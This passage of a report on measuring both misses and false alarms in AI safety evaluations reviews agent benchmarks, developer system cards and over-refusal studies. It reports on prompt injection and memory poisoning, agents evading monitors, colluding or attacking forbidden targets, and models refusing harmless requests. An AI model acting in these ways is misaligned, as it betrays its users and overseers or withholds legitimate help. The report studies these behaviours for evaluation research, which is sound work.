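The *Matthews correlation* is the correlation between the system's decisions and the true labels. Unlike F1, it uses all four outcomes, but it has no setting for costs and falls when danger is rare. If it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, random guessing scores 0.5 at any prevalence, which makes it easier than F1 to compare with chance. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) confirmed the 0.5 score by simulation.

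Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures on two tests. The first was whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either deals purely with statistical performance or takes proper account of costs. Only F1 failed both. The researchers also show that improving a model can worsen its score. When they corrected the tumour model's probabilities, which had been too low, its scores got worse on most of the measures that fail the first test.

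### The dispute over precision-recall curves

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still depends on assumptions about costs. Flores and colleagues describe the statistician David Hand's result that, for a calibrated model, AUROC is equivalent to an average of expected costs over many cost ratios, with weights determined by the model's own scores. The AUROCs of two models can therefore reflect different assumptions about the harm of a miss. A detector with a high AUROC can also have poor precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report one with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision is under 8% when 2% of sessions are attacks.

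Figures like these lead many researchers to prefer the *precision-recall curve*, which plots precision against the hit rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is called the AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. With ten positive and ten negative cases, precision is 60%. With five positive and fifteen negative cases, it is 33%, although the point on the ROC plot is the same. They argue that ROC plots give too favourable an impression when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still gives similar advice, because many false alarms can amount to a small false-alarm rate.

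McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that AUPRC is generally better for comparing models when positives are rare. Their argument starts from two formulas, both based on the false-alarm rates found by setting the threshold at each dangerous case's score. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. AUPRC is 1 minus (1 − π) times the average after each rate is divided by the share of all cases scoring above that threshold. The division gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring cases.

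The choice between the two areas therefore depends on which error is worse. AUPRC suits a laboratory that can afford to test only its most promising drug candidates, because a false alarm near the top of the list wastes money. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where a miss is the worse error and the mistakes that matter are among positive cases with low scores. They found 424 papers that made the general claim for AUPRC, 167 of them without citing anything.

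They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPRC made the detector worse for the group with fewer positives. The evidence from real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups' prevalences were similar. If the same effect occurs across different kinds of danger, a developer who selects a filter by AUPRC might improve detection of common fraud requests while neglecting rare requests about biological weapons.

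Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, add that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from a point on a ROC curve, so the information about precision is not lost. In their simulation, the same point corresponded to a precision of 0.87 when there were nine negatives per positive and 0.39 when there were 99.

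Saito and Rehmsmeier are mostly concerned with how people read a plot, and McDermott and colleagues with how to pick a model, so both can be right. For safety tests, though, the observation by Richardson and colleagues is decisive in practice. An AUPRC from a test set that is half dangerous reflects precision when half of all requests are dangerous, and nobody can convert it to another prevalence without the underlying rates. Even a random guesser's AUPRC depends on the share of positive cases. Hermary and colleagues point out that it is about 0.90 on one common benchmark, because 90% of that benchmark's cases are positive. *Resolving power* (2023) notes a different problem, that the estimated curve becomes imprecise when a test set has very few dangerous cases. An evaluator can avoid both problems by measuring the two error rates on enough cases of each kind and calculating precision for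 the prevalence expected in use.

### Scores with explicit costs

Some scores make explicit the assumption about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. The simplest is the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 1%, but the choice of 1% needs a justification. If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every dangerous case, so even a perfect hit rate would give a precision of only about 9%.

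A *cost curve* shows every combination of cost and prevalence at once. The horizontal axis is the share of the possible harm that comes from misses:

w = π × miss cost ÷ [π × miss cost + (1 − π) × false-alarm cost]

The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of the highest possible cost, which is w × miss rate + (1 − w) × false-alarm rate. Each system with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The lines for Models A and B cross at w = 0.52, with B having the lower expected cost to the left of that point and A to the right. A reader who disagrees with the developer about costs can look at a different part of the same graph.

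Medical researchers more often use *net benefit*:

net benefit = hits ÷ all cases − (false alarms ÷ all cases) × (false-alarm cost ÷ miss cost)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, Model A has a net benefit of 750 per million requests and Model B has 760. This means B does as much good as a system that catches 760 dangerous requests per million with no false alarms. Net benefit always ranks systems in the same order as expected cost, because it equals the prevalence minus the ratio of expected cost to miss cost. It may be easier to explain than expected cost, since it is measured in dangerous requests caught. A system that answers everything has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means that the filter does more harm than good.

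### When nobody knows the costs

Weighing errors this way requires numbers that safety researchers rarely have. Nobody can say with confidence how many refused homework questions are as bad as one answer that helps someone make a pathogen. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 grade harms by severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their grades.

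Catastrophic harms make the difficulty worse, because a bad enough miss outweighs everything else in the formula. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms and the prevalence is 1 in 1,000, the best threshold for Model B would refuse about 91% of harmless requests. If a miss is infinitely bad, the best policy is to refuse everything, and the formula can't help anyone run a useful service.

Prevalence may be unknown too, and it varies between kinds of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by how often such requests occur in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, they list refusal rates of 98% on self-harm and 85% on sexual content, which look fairly similar. Requests about sexual content are over a hundred times more common, however, so the multiplication gives about one exposure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per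 110 for sexual content. (The published table has a different figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

Attackers can also send more dangerous requests when they find a weakness, and they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past Model B, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. For Model A, with a 5% chance per attempt, the figure is 40%. Real attempts are not independent, but the miss rate per request still understates a persistent attacker's chance of success.

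These are good objections to a single expected cost based on guessed numbers, but weaker objections to considering costs at all, since every threshold implies a cost ratio even if no one has written it down.

People who can't agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss may agree on upper and lower limits. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries settled on risk thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The model had a higher net benefit across that whole range than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, so the clinicians did not need to agree on a single threshold.

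Narrowing the range of cost ratios can also change which model looks best. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines recommend preventive treatment for this disease at a risk between 1.66% and 3%. One model was the worst of four when they averaged over all possible cost ratios, but the best when they averaged over that interval. In the example of Models A and B, an operator who is sure only that a miss is as bad as between 2,000 and 10,000 false alarms can choose A without knowing more.

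**A limit on false alarms.** An operator can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate and catch as many dangerous cases as possible within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933, shows that the best way to do this is again to put a threshold on the likelihood ratio. With this method, the operator doesn't need to know the costs of errors or how common dangerous cases are. Harmless users also have no reason to adapt to the detector, so its false-alarm rate should be more stable than its hit rate when attackers try to evade it.

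Suppose the budget lets reviewers handle 1,000 false alarms per million requests, or 0.1%. On its ROC curve, Model B would then catch only 31% of dangerous requests. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this would be the best threshold only if a miss were about ten times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks a miss is far worse than that has a reason to hire more reviewers. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimum hit rates and correct-pass rates for a similar reason. These minimums lead to thresholds that depend on the rest of the situation and may not match anyone's view of how bad each error is.

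A limit can also apply to precision. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) maximises the hit rate while capping the share of alarms that are false. This protects reviewers' trust more directly, but that share depends on how common dangerous cases are.

**The worst case.** If attackers control the prevalence, an operator can choose the threshold whose highest possible cost is lowest. Expected cost changes in a straight line with π, so the worst case is always at one end of the range of possible prevalences. If prevalence could be anything from 0 to 1, the best threshold is where miss cost × miss rate equals false-alarm cost × false-alarm rate. The results for Model B, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, show how much this caution costs:

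| What the operator assumes about prevalence | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| It is 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| It is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 34% | 1.4% |
| It could be anything | 72% | 0.07% |

Operators who prepare for every possible prevalence of dangerous requests have to include the case where all requests are dangerous, which leads to more false alarms for harmless users. Assuming a realistic upper limit on prevalence is more useful. Operators can also set separate thresholds for separate topics, as Anthropic did for biology queries to Claude Fable 5.

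### ScopeJudge: two settings instead of one winner

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) faced this choice with AI agents that test the security of computer systems. A client has the agent attack some machines but forbids it to touch others. Leaving the permitted scope can disrupt the client's business or even be a crime, so a second language model, the judge, inspects each action before it runs and can reject it.

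The benchmark contains 4,897 actions from 100 agent runs, on tasks designed so that the easiest route to the goal breaks the rules. Five professional security testers labelled every action, and a majority vote decided whether it was a violation. The testers were unanimous on 88% of the actions. About 7.7% of all actions were violations. Caldwell and colleagues kept the proportion that the agents produced, because adding more violations would have distorted precision.

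They tested eight judges with five amounts of context. With only a general policy and the proposed action, seven of the eight caught almost no violations, because the limits were in the client's request. Once the judges could read the request, they caught between 60% and 94%. Further context had mixed effects. Giving GLM-5.2, an open model, the full record of the run instead of the request alone raised its *d'* from about 2.1 to 2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly became more reluctant to reject anything. Its *c* rose from about 0.2 to 1.1, and the share of violations it caught fell from 81% to 44%.

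The highest F1 was 0.66, for GLM-5.2 with the full record. Scoring each human tester against the majority of the others gives an average of 0.78. Caldwell and colleagues did not simply recommend the setting with the highest F1, because a missed violation is worse than a needless rejection. They recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and the list of earlier actions for clients who care about cost, and Claude Opus 4.8 with only the request where a violation would be unacceptable. Their published precision and hit rates imply these counts per 1,000 actions:

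| Judge and context | F1 | Violations missed | False alarms | Price of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, full record | 0.66 | 10.6 | 59 | $6.01 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier actions | 0.64 | 9.9 | 67 | $3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 0.55 | 4.5 | 115 | $4.20 |
| Reject every action | 0.14 | 0 | 923 | – |

By the formula given earlier, an F1 of 0.66 allows about two false alarms for each extra violation caught. A client who agrees with that ratio should use GLM-5.2. Compared with the cheaper GLM-5.2 setting, Opus misses 5.4 fewer violations and raises about 49 more false alarms, or about nine per extra catch. Opus is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a violation is worse than about nine needless interruptions, despite its much lower F1. If a violation is worse than about 180 interruptions, rejecting everything is better still, which in practice means that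 a person should approve each action or do the work themselves.

The reason to choose the cheaper GLM-5.2 setting over the full record is that judging costs less. The difference in their hit rates comes from about four violations in the whole benchmark, and Caldwell and colleagues ran each setting only once. The difference in hit rates between Opus and the cheaper GLM-5.2 setting comes from about 26 violations.

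The figure of nine also depends on how common violations are, and they are common here because the tasks tempt the agents to break the rules. If only 1 action in 1,000 were a violation and the judges kept the same error rates, precision would fall from 50% to about 1.2% for the cheaper GLM-5.2 setting and from 39% to about 0.7% for Opus. Opus would then be worth choosing only if missing one violation were worse than about 750 false alarms.

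## What published evaluations report and leave out

Calculating *d'* or an expected cost requires both error rates from the same system. Most published safety tests of AI agents report only one. Chatbot developers more often publish both, but not always for the product people use.

### What 40 agent benchmarks measure

Between January and March 2026, Li and colleagues searched four research databases and the proceedings of five conferences for agent-safety benchmarks. They kept those that test agents able to use tools, run code or act in an environment, explicitly measure safety, and come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For each of the 40 that qualified, they recorded how it treats the agent's usefulness:

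| Treatment of usefulness | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measures only unsafe behaviour | 24 | InjecAgent: how often an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads |
| Reports usefulness separately | 12 | AgentDojo: the same kind of attack, plus the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes |
| Combines safety and usefulness in one score | 3 | ST-WebAgentBench: the share of tasks completed without breaking a policy |
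| Tests for over-refusal | 1 | MobileSafetyBench: agents that operate a phone |

The counts are approximate. Li and colleagues had three language models look for mistakes in their coding of which risks each benchmark covers, but they describe no such check on the codes for usefulness. At least one of those codes is doubtful, because WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, is among the 24 even though they elsewhere call it one of the exceptions that take usefulness into account.

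A few of the 24 don't need harmless cases. RepliBench, for instance, tests whether an agent can copy itself onto other computers, and a test of ability has no false alarms to measure.

Most of the other safety-only benchmarks reward an agent that declines every task, and also one that is too incapable to do much harm. WASP calls the second case "security by incompetence". Attacks on the web agents it tested partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, and often went no further only because the agent could not complete the attacker's task. A more capable agent with the same judgement would score worse. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents' safety at equal levels of usefulness on harmless tasks, much as one compares detectors' hit rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

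Even the benchmarks that report usefulness rarely give a false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. The other 22% may include refusals as well as failed attempts, so its false-alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 22%. AgentPoison and MINJA, also among the 12, study attackers who corrupt an agent's memory. They measure how well the agent still handles normal tasks after the attack, since a sudden drop would expose the attacker, so their usefulness scores have little to do with refusals.

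ColludeBench, which tests a way of detecting AI agents that secretly collude, for example to fix prices, comes closer. In a study of 600 runs, the detector had a 100% hit rate and raised no false alarms. But even if all 600 runs had been honest, that result would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 0.5%.

The combined scores have the same weakness as F1. Suppose one agent completes 40 of 100 tasks within the rules and declines the rest. Another completes 90 but breaks a policy in 50 of them. Both score 40% on ST-WebAgentBench's measure, even though the first agent's failures are all refusals and the second's are mostly policy violations.

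Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases that pass or fail. Pass-or-fail labels are enough to calculate both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so this figure measures a different problem from the 24 out of 40, although the two are sometimes quoted together as if they measured the same thing. The labels don't record severity, so a rude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent each count as one failure. A benchmark could grade every harmful response from 1 to 5 and still include no harmless requests. Yu and colleagues also note that benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret, whichever error they measure.

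### What developers report

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes the model and its safety tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, Anthropic reports that 98.76% of the model's responses to rule-breaking requests were harmless, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. A separate section covers refusals of harmless requests.

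The second figure became more useful as the first approached its maximum. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, gave harmless responses to 99.78% of rule-breaking requests, which left almost no room to distinguish it from its successors. But according to Anthropic, it also refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusal rate was still tiny, but it had more than quadrupled, and the score on rule-breaking requests doesn't show that increase.

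OpenAI has used an automatic grader with two checks. *Not_unsafe* is the share of responses that contain nothing the company's policies forbid. *Not_overrefuse* is the share of harmless requests that the model complied with. Subtracting each from one gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, respectively, apart from the grader's own mistakes. A response that neither refuses nor complies, such as a clarifying question, can pass the first check and fail the second.

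Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on security-related tasks in Claude Code, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those that could serve attack or defence) but refused malicious requests least often. Publishing only the refusals of malicious requests would have hidden both Sonnet 5's additional refusals of harmless requests and Opus 5.5's greater helpfulness on harmless and dual-use tasks.

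A change of threshold alone could produce either pattern. For instance, if a successor to Model B refused 95% of dangerous requests, it would be better than Model B at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones only if it refused fewer than about 17% of the harmless ones. Both rates could rise whether or not the successor was better at this, so readers need the rates themselves.

Changing the threshold alone cannot raise a model's hit rate and lower its false-alarm rate together, so a model that does both has become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra improved in both directions and calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the claim with a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness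 on legitimate ones. For individual categories of harm, however, the main measure is only the rate of safe responses.

Other comparisons of the same model cover only dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the standard theory holds and Sol refused 1% of comparable harmless requests, Sol could reach 91.5% just by lowering its threshold, but it would then refuse about 12% of the harmless requests. If Sol originally refused only 0.1% of them, that figure would be about 2.6%. Astra's false-alarm rate on harmless security questions would show how much of the gain comes from better judgement. The Pareto chart suggests that at least some of it does, but the legitimate requests in that chart are not specifically about hacking.

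The way developers choose test cases can exaggerate such gains. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models write prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, and says lower scores for those earlier models are therefore expected. A new model would probably do better on these prompts even if it were no harder to attack overall, because its weaknesses may be different. The same problem would arise with harmless requests that a developer collected because the previous model had wrongly refused them.

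### Agents that stop too often

For agents, the counterpart of over-refusal is giving up or asking for permission unnecessarily, which developers' tests often don't measure. One of OpenAI's tests begins just after a monitor has blocked an agent's action. The agent fails if it retries something similar or tries to get around the monitor, and passes if it either finds a safer way to do the task or abandons it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none, but an agent that gave up every time would also have had no failures.

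OpenAI's test of agents in simulated workplaces has a similar gap. It measured how often the agents caused unintended outcomes, such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases, with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. If Astra interrupts its users as often as Sol does, the policy prevents far fewer unintended outcomes per interruption with Astra. The results include the unintended outcomes but not the needless requests for approval, so they don't show whether the policy is still worthwhile.

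One of OpenAI's tests includes a modest check on usefulness. The company gave models hacking exercises and left an easier target in the surrounding test system, which the models were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately in 1.3% of runs. That rate is low, but the exercises were extremely difficult, and the successes are some evidence that Astra did not avoid the forbidden target simply by refusing to work.

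### What counts as a false positive

A developer's count of false positives may leave out some of the harmless requests its system blocked. Anthropic says that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, and defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. But the company also intends the classifiers to block some benign requests as a safety margin. If a student's harmless question is blocked because it falls within that margin, it is a false alarm as this report has used the term, but not a false positive under Anthropic's definition.

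Denominators vary as well. ToolEmu is a benchmark in which one language model imitates an agent's tools and another looks for dangerous mistakes. Human reviewers checked a sample of these mistakes and judged 68.8% to be real risks. The remaining 31.2% is one minus precision, although Li and colleagues call it a false-positive rate. A false-positive rate would be the share of *safe* runs that the benchmark wrongly flagged, which could be much lower or much higher.

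### Two numbers from two different systems

A developer can publish a correct miss rate and a correct false-alarm rate that together describe no real system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The chatbot alone misses 10% of dangerous requests and refuses 0.2% of harmless ones. The filter alone misses 10% and blocks 5%. If their errors are independent, the possible reports look like this:

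| What the company reports | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 10% | 0.2% | 4.2 |
| Chatbot with filter | 1% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| Misses with the filter, false alarms without it | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2 |

The last row describes a better product than any the company has built, even though each number in it was measured honestly. Each of the first two rows is a valid pair of numbers, and which one a reader needs depends on whether the question is about the model or the product.

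System cards mostly describe the model, not the safeguards deployed around it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But people who use Fable 5 also encounter its conservatively tuned classifiers, which sometimes catch harmless requests and hand them to a less capable model. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests for the next version on Claude Mythos 5.1, while the classifiers that block some benign uses are on Fable 5.1. It also tested Opus 5.5's behaviour on security tasks without the additional safeguards used in production. It found that the model helps readily and seldom refuses, which covers both kinds of error for the model alone, but customers may have a rather different experience with those safeguards in place.

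OpenAI also runs its safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, to make sure that the model's own behaviour is good enough. Adding a filter that only blocks things can reduce misses and increase false alarms, but never the reverse. A developer who tests the model only without safeguards is therefore likely to overstate the product's misses and understate its false alarms.

The two rates also need to come from the same threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher with a flagged account might face many more false alarms than an ordinary user, so one false-alarm rate cannot describe both. Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model thinks before answering, may shift the rates too. For an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest setting, which represents most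 use, and capabilities at the highest. Each choice is sensible on its own, but the two results don't show the trade-off between safety and usefulness at any one setting.

Readers can't take a missing error rate from another benchmark, because benchmarks differ too much. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement about which were safest (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 obeyed planted instructions 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent, although both hide the instructions in data that the agent reads. They consider the AgentDojo result real because models ranked similarly in most of its simulated workplaces. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the score were accidentally reversed, so that resisting an attack counted as obeying it. The contrast is extreme enough that it needs checking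 before anyone draws conclusions about GPT-5.4.

Li and colleagues propose that future benchmarks publish several measures, including a combined score for safety and usefulness, the over-refusal rate on harmless tasks, and 95% confidence intervals. This would fill the most obvious gap, but the proposal would be stronger if it explicitly required benchmarks to measure both false alarms and misses on the same system with the same settings.

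### Should some tests score only misses?

There are good arguments for concentrating on misses. Agents can take irreversible actions, such as sending an email or transferring money, while a person can usually repeat a refused request. Attackers also keep trying. OpenAI reports that when the security company Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario to hijack GPT-6 Astra with planted instructions, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harmless users seldom try 15 times, but those who rephrase a refused question may well get an answer, so the false-alarm rate per request can overstate the harm done to them.

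Irreversible harm is a reason to give misses more weight, but calculating expected harm still requires both rates, however heavily misses are weighted. Some false alarms also cause irreversible harm. If an assistant refuses to analyse malicious code while a security team is fighting off an intruder, an answer the next morning may come too late.

Someone who wants to prove that a system is safe may argue that only misses matter for the proof. If a model gives no harmful response to 3,000 dangerous test requests, its miss rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Adding harmless requests to the test would not lower this limit.

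That is correct, but the limit applies only to the threshold that the developer tested, and false alarms put pressure on the developer to change it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, and it had adjusted the safeguards by Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's wider safety margin against jailbreaks as temporary while it works on its classifiers' false-positive rate. A better classifier may reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through, but developers need to measure both errors again to find out. Users may also switch a safeguard off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts, and its measured miss rate then no longer applies.

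Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes a different argument for prioritizing misses, based on laboratory safety. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a benchmark whose developers concluded that current models are unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that the AI would be working beside a person. If the person notices 80% of hazards and the AI independently notices 70%, both miss only 6% (20% × 30%). Radpour considers an unnecessary warning a minor interruption that may even make a tired researcher stop and think, whereas a hazard that nobody mentions can cause an explosion.

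The argument is a good reason not to demand near-perfect detection from an assistant that only gives advice. But the calculation uses the assistant's hit rate and ignores its false alarms, so the best assistant by this measure would warn about everything and leave no hazards undetected. If the researcher acted on only one in five of its warnings, 16% of hazards would still get through, compared with 6% for an assistant with a 70% hit rate whose warnings were all heeded. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts, and false alarms are an obvious reason for them to stop.

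The argument also applies less well to systems that refuse or block. A chatbot that declines to discuss a hazardous chemical gives the researcher no extra warning, so the researcher's own 20% miss rate is unchanged.

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a person whose question goes unanswered can complain, while someone who gets help with a crime will not report it. Deliberate tests are therefore more necessary for misses. But companies can't count false alarms from complaints or logs alone. Many people give up without complaining, and agents often retry a blocked action without telling anyone. Logs record every alarm, but someone has to judge which ones were wrong. Anthropic reports that safeguards for Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure includes both correct and false alarms.

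A company could leave false alarms to its product team, which has a commercial reason to reduce them. This can work if the product team and the safety team share their results. If they don't, the safety team can lower the threshold and report fewer misses, and the product team can raise it again and report fewer complaints, while the system gets no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. People outside the company know even less, because they can read the system card but not the product team's data.

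## Experiments on models that refuse requests

Chatbots are the easiest systems to test for both errors because a researcher can send the same chatbot dangerous and harmless requests and count the refusals. The experiments suggest that an operator's instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses, while training can also improve its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

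XSTest, an influential early test of over-refusal published in 2024, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 dangerous ones for contrast. Many of the harmless prompts are hard negatives that use an alarming word innocently. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refusing to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

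OR-Bench, from the same year, applied the idea on a much larger scale, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes this correlation as strong. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern if the models are about equally good at telling toxic requests from harmless ones and differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing.

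Al Hasan and Biswas later tested 21 open models on OR-Bench and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe responses to toxic ones. They concluded that the two errors are independent, but the result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 12% of the toxic ones. Without it, the correlation is about −0.38. This is a weaker version of the older pattern, but with only 20 models, a correlation that size could be due to chance.

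Four of their models show why a correlation can mislead. In this table, any safe response to a toxic prompt counts as a hit, whether or not the model refused:

| Model | Unsafe responses to toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
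| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mainly in threshold, so one makes more false alarms and the other more misses. Qwen and Airavata differ mainly in discriminability, so Airavata makes more of both errors. If a group of models contains both kinds of difference, the correlation between false alarms and misses can be near zero, even though lowering any one model's threshold would increase its false alarms.

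### What a system prompt changes

An operator who wants fewer misses might add "Avoid helping with unsafe requests" to the system prompt. In an experiment published in November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested what such instructions do. They wrote 72 system prompts of eight kinds, each of which gives priority to one aim:

- answering directly
- refusing harmful requests
- asking for clarification
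- relying on evidence
- obeying higher-priority instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- giving safe partial help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each kind of prompt had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts stated only the aim, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the clearest also included instructions for doubtful cases.

They tested 13 models. Ten open models received the same 850 requests under every system prompt, 600 of them dangerous and 250 harmless. The requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth then calculated how much of the variation in *d'* and *c* each factor explained:

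| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

These figures are partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. Each figure has its own denominator, so a column can add up to more than 1.

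The kind of system prompt affected the criterion much more than discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering, and the average *c* fell from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a *d'* of 2.4, that change would raise the hit rate from about 74% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 6.7%.

Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but on average barely changed how well they chose what to refuse. The average *c* fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback rule, while the average *d'* was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

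The choice of model mattered more than the system prompt for both measures. The prompts that gave the highest *d'* varied between models, and the analysis treats such differences as unexplained variation, so the averages may hide prompts that suit a particular model. An operator may therefore find a prompt that improves one model's judgement, but would have to test it on harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

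The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is thin, because only eight of their 28 to 30 requests were both dangerous and given to all the other models. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the 28 requests that all 13 models had in common, and again on the ten open models alone. Both times, the kind of prompt affected *c* (0.215 and 0.360) more than *d'* (0.060 and 0.063). The main finding is therefore fairly secure, at least for open models. The commercial models' ranking remains uncertain, even though their estimated *d'* ranges from 2.88 for Opus to 4.08 for Gemini.

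The scoring also penalizes safe partial help, which counts as not refusing and so as a miss when the request is dangerous. System prompts that asked for safe partial help raised its share of responses from 2.8% to 6.8%. These prompts could therefore make a model look worse at catching dangerous requests even when it was handling them well.

### How the choice of harmless prompts changes the result

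A false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts a test contains. Al Hasan and Biswas ran the same models on several benchmarks, and the ranking changed completely between OR-Bench and XSTest:

| Model | Refused on OR-Bench | Refused on XSTest, as published | Refused on XSTest, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 17.6% |
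| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The published XSTest false-alarm rates seem to use all 450 prompts in the test as the denominator, although only 250 of them are harmless. Every published rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 450. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, and the last column shows these corrected rates.

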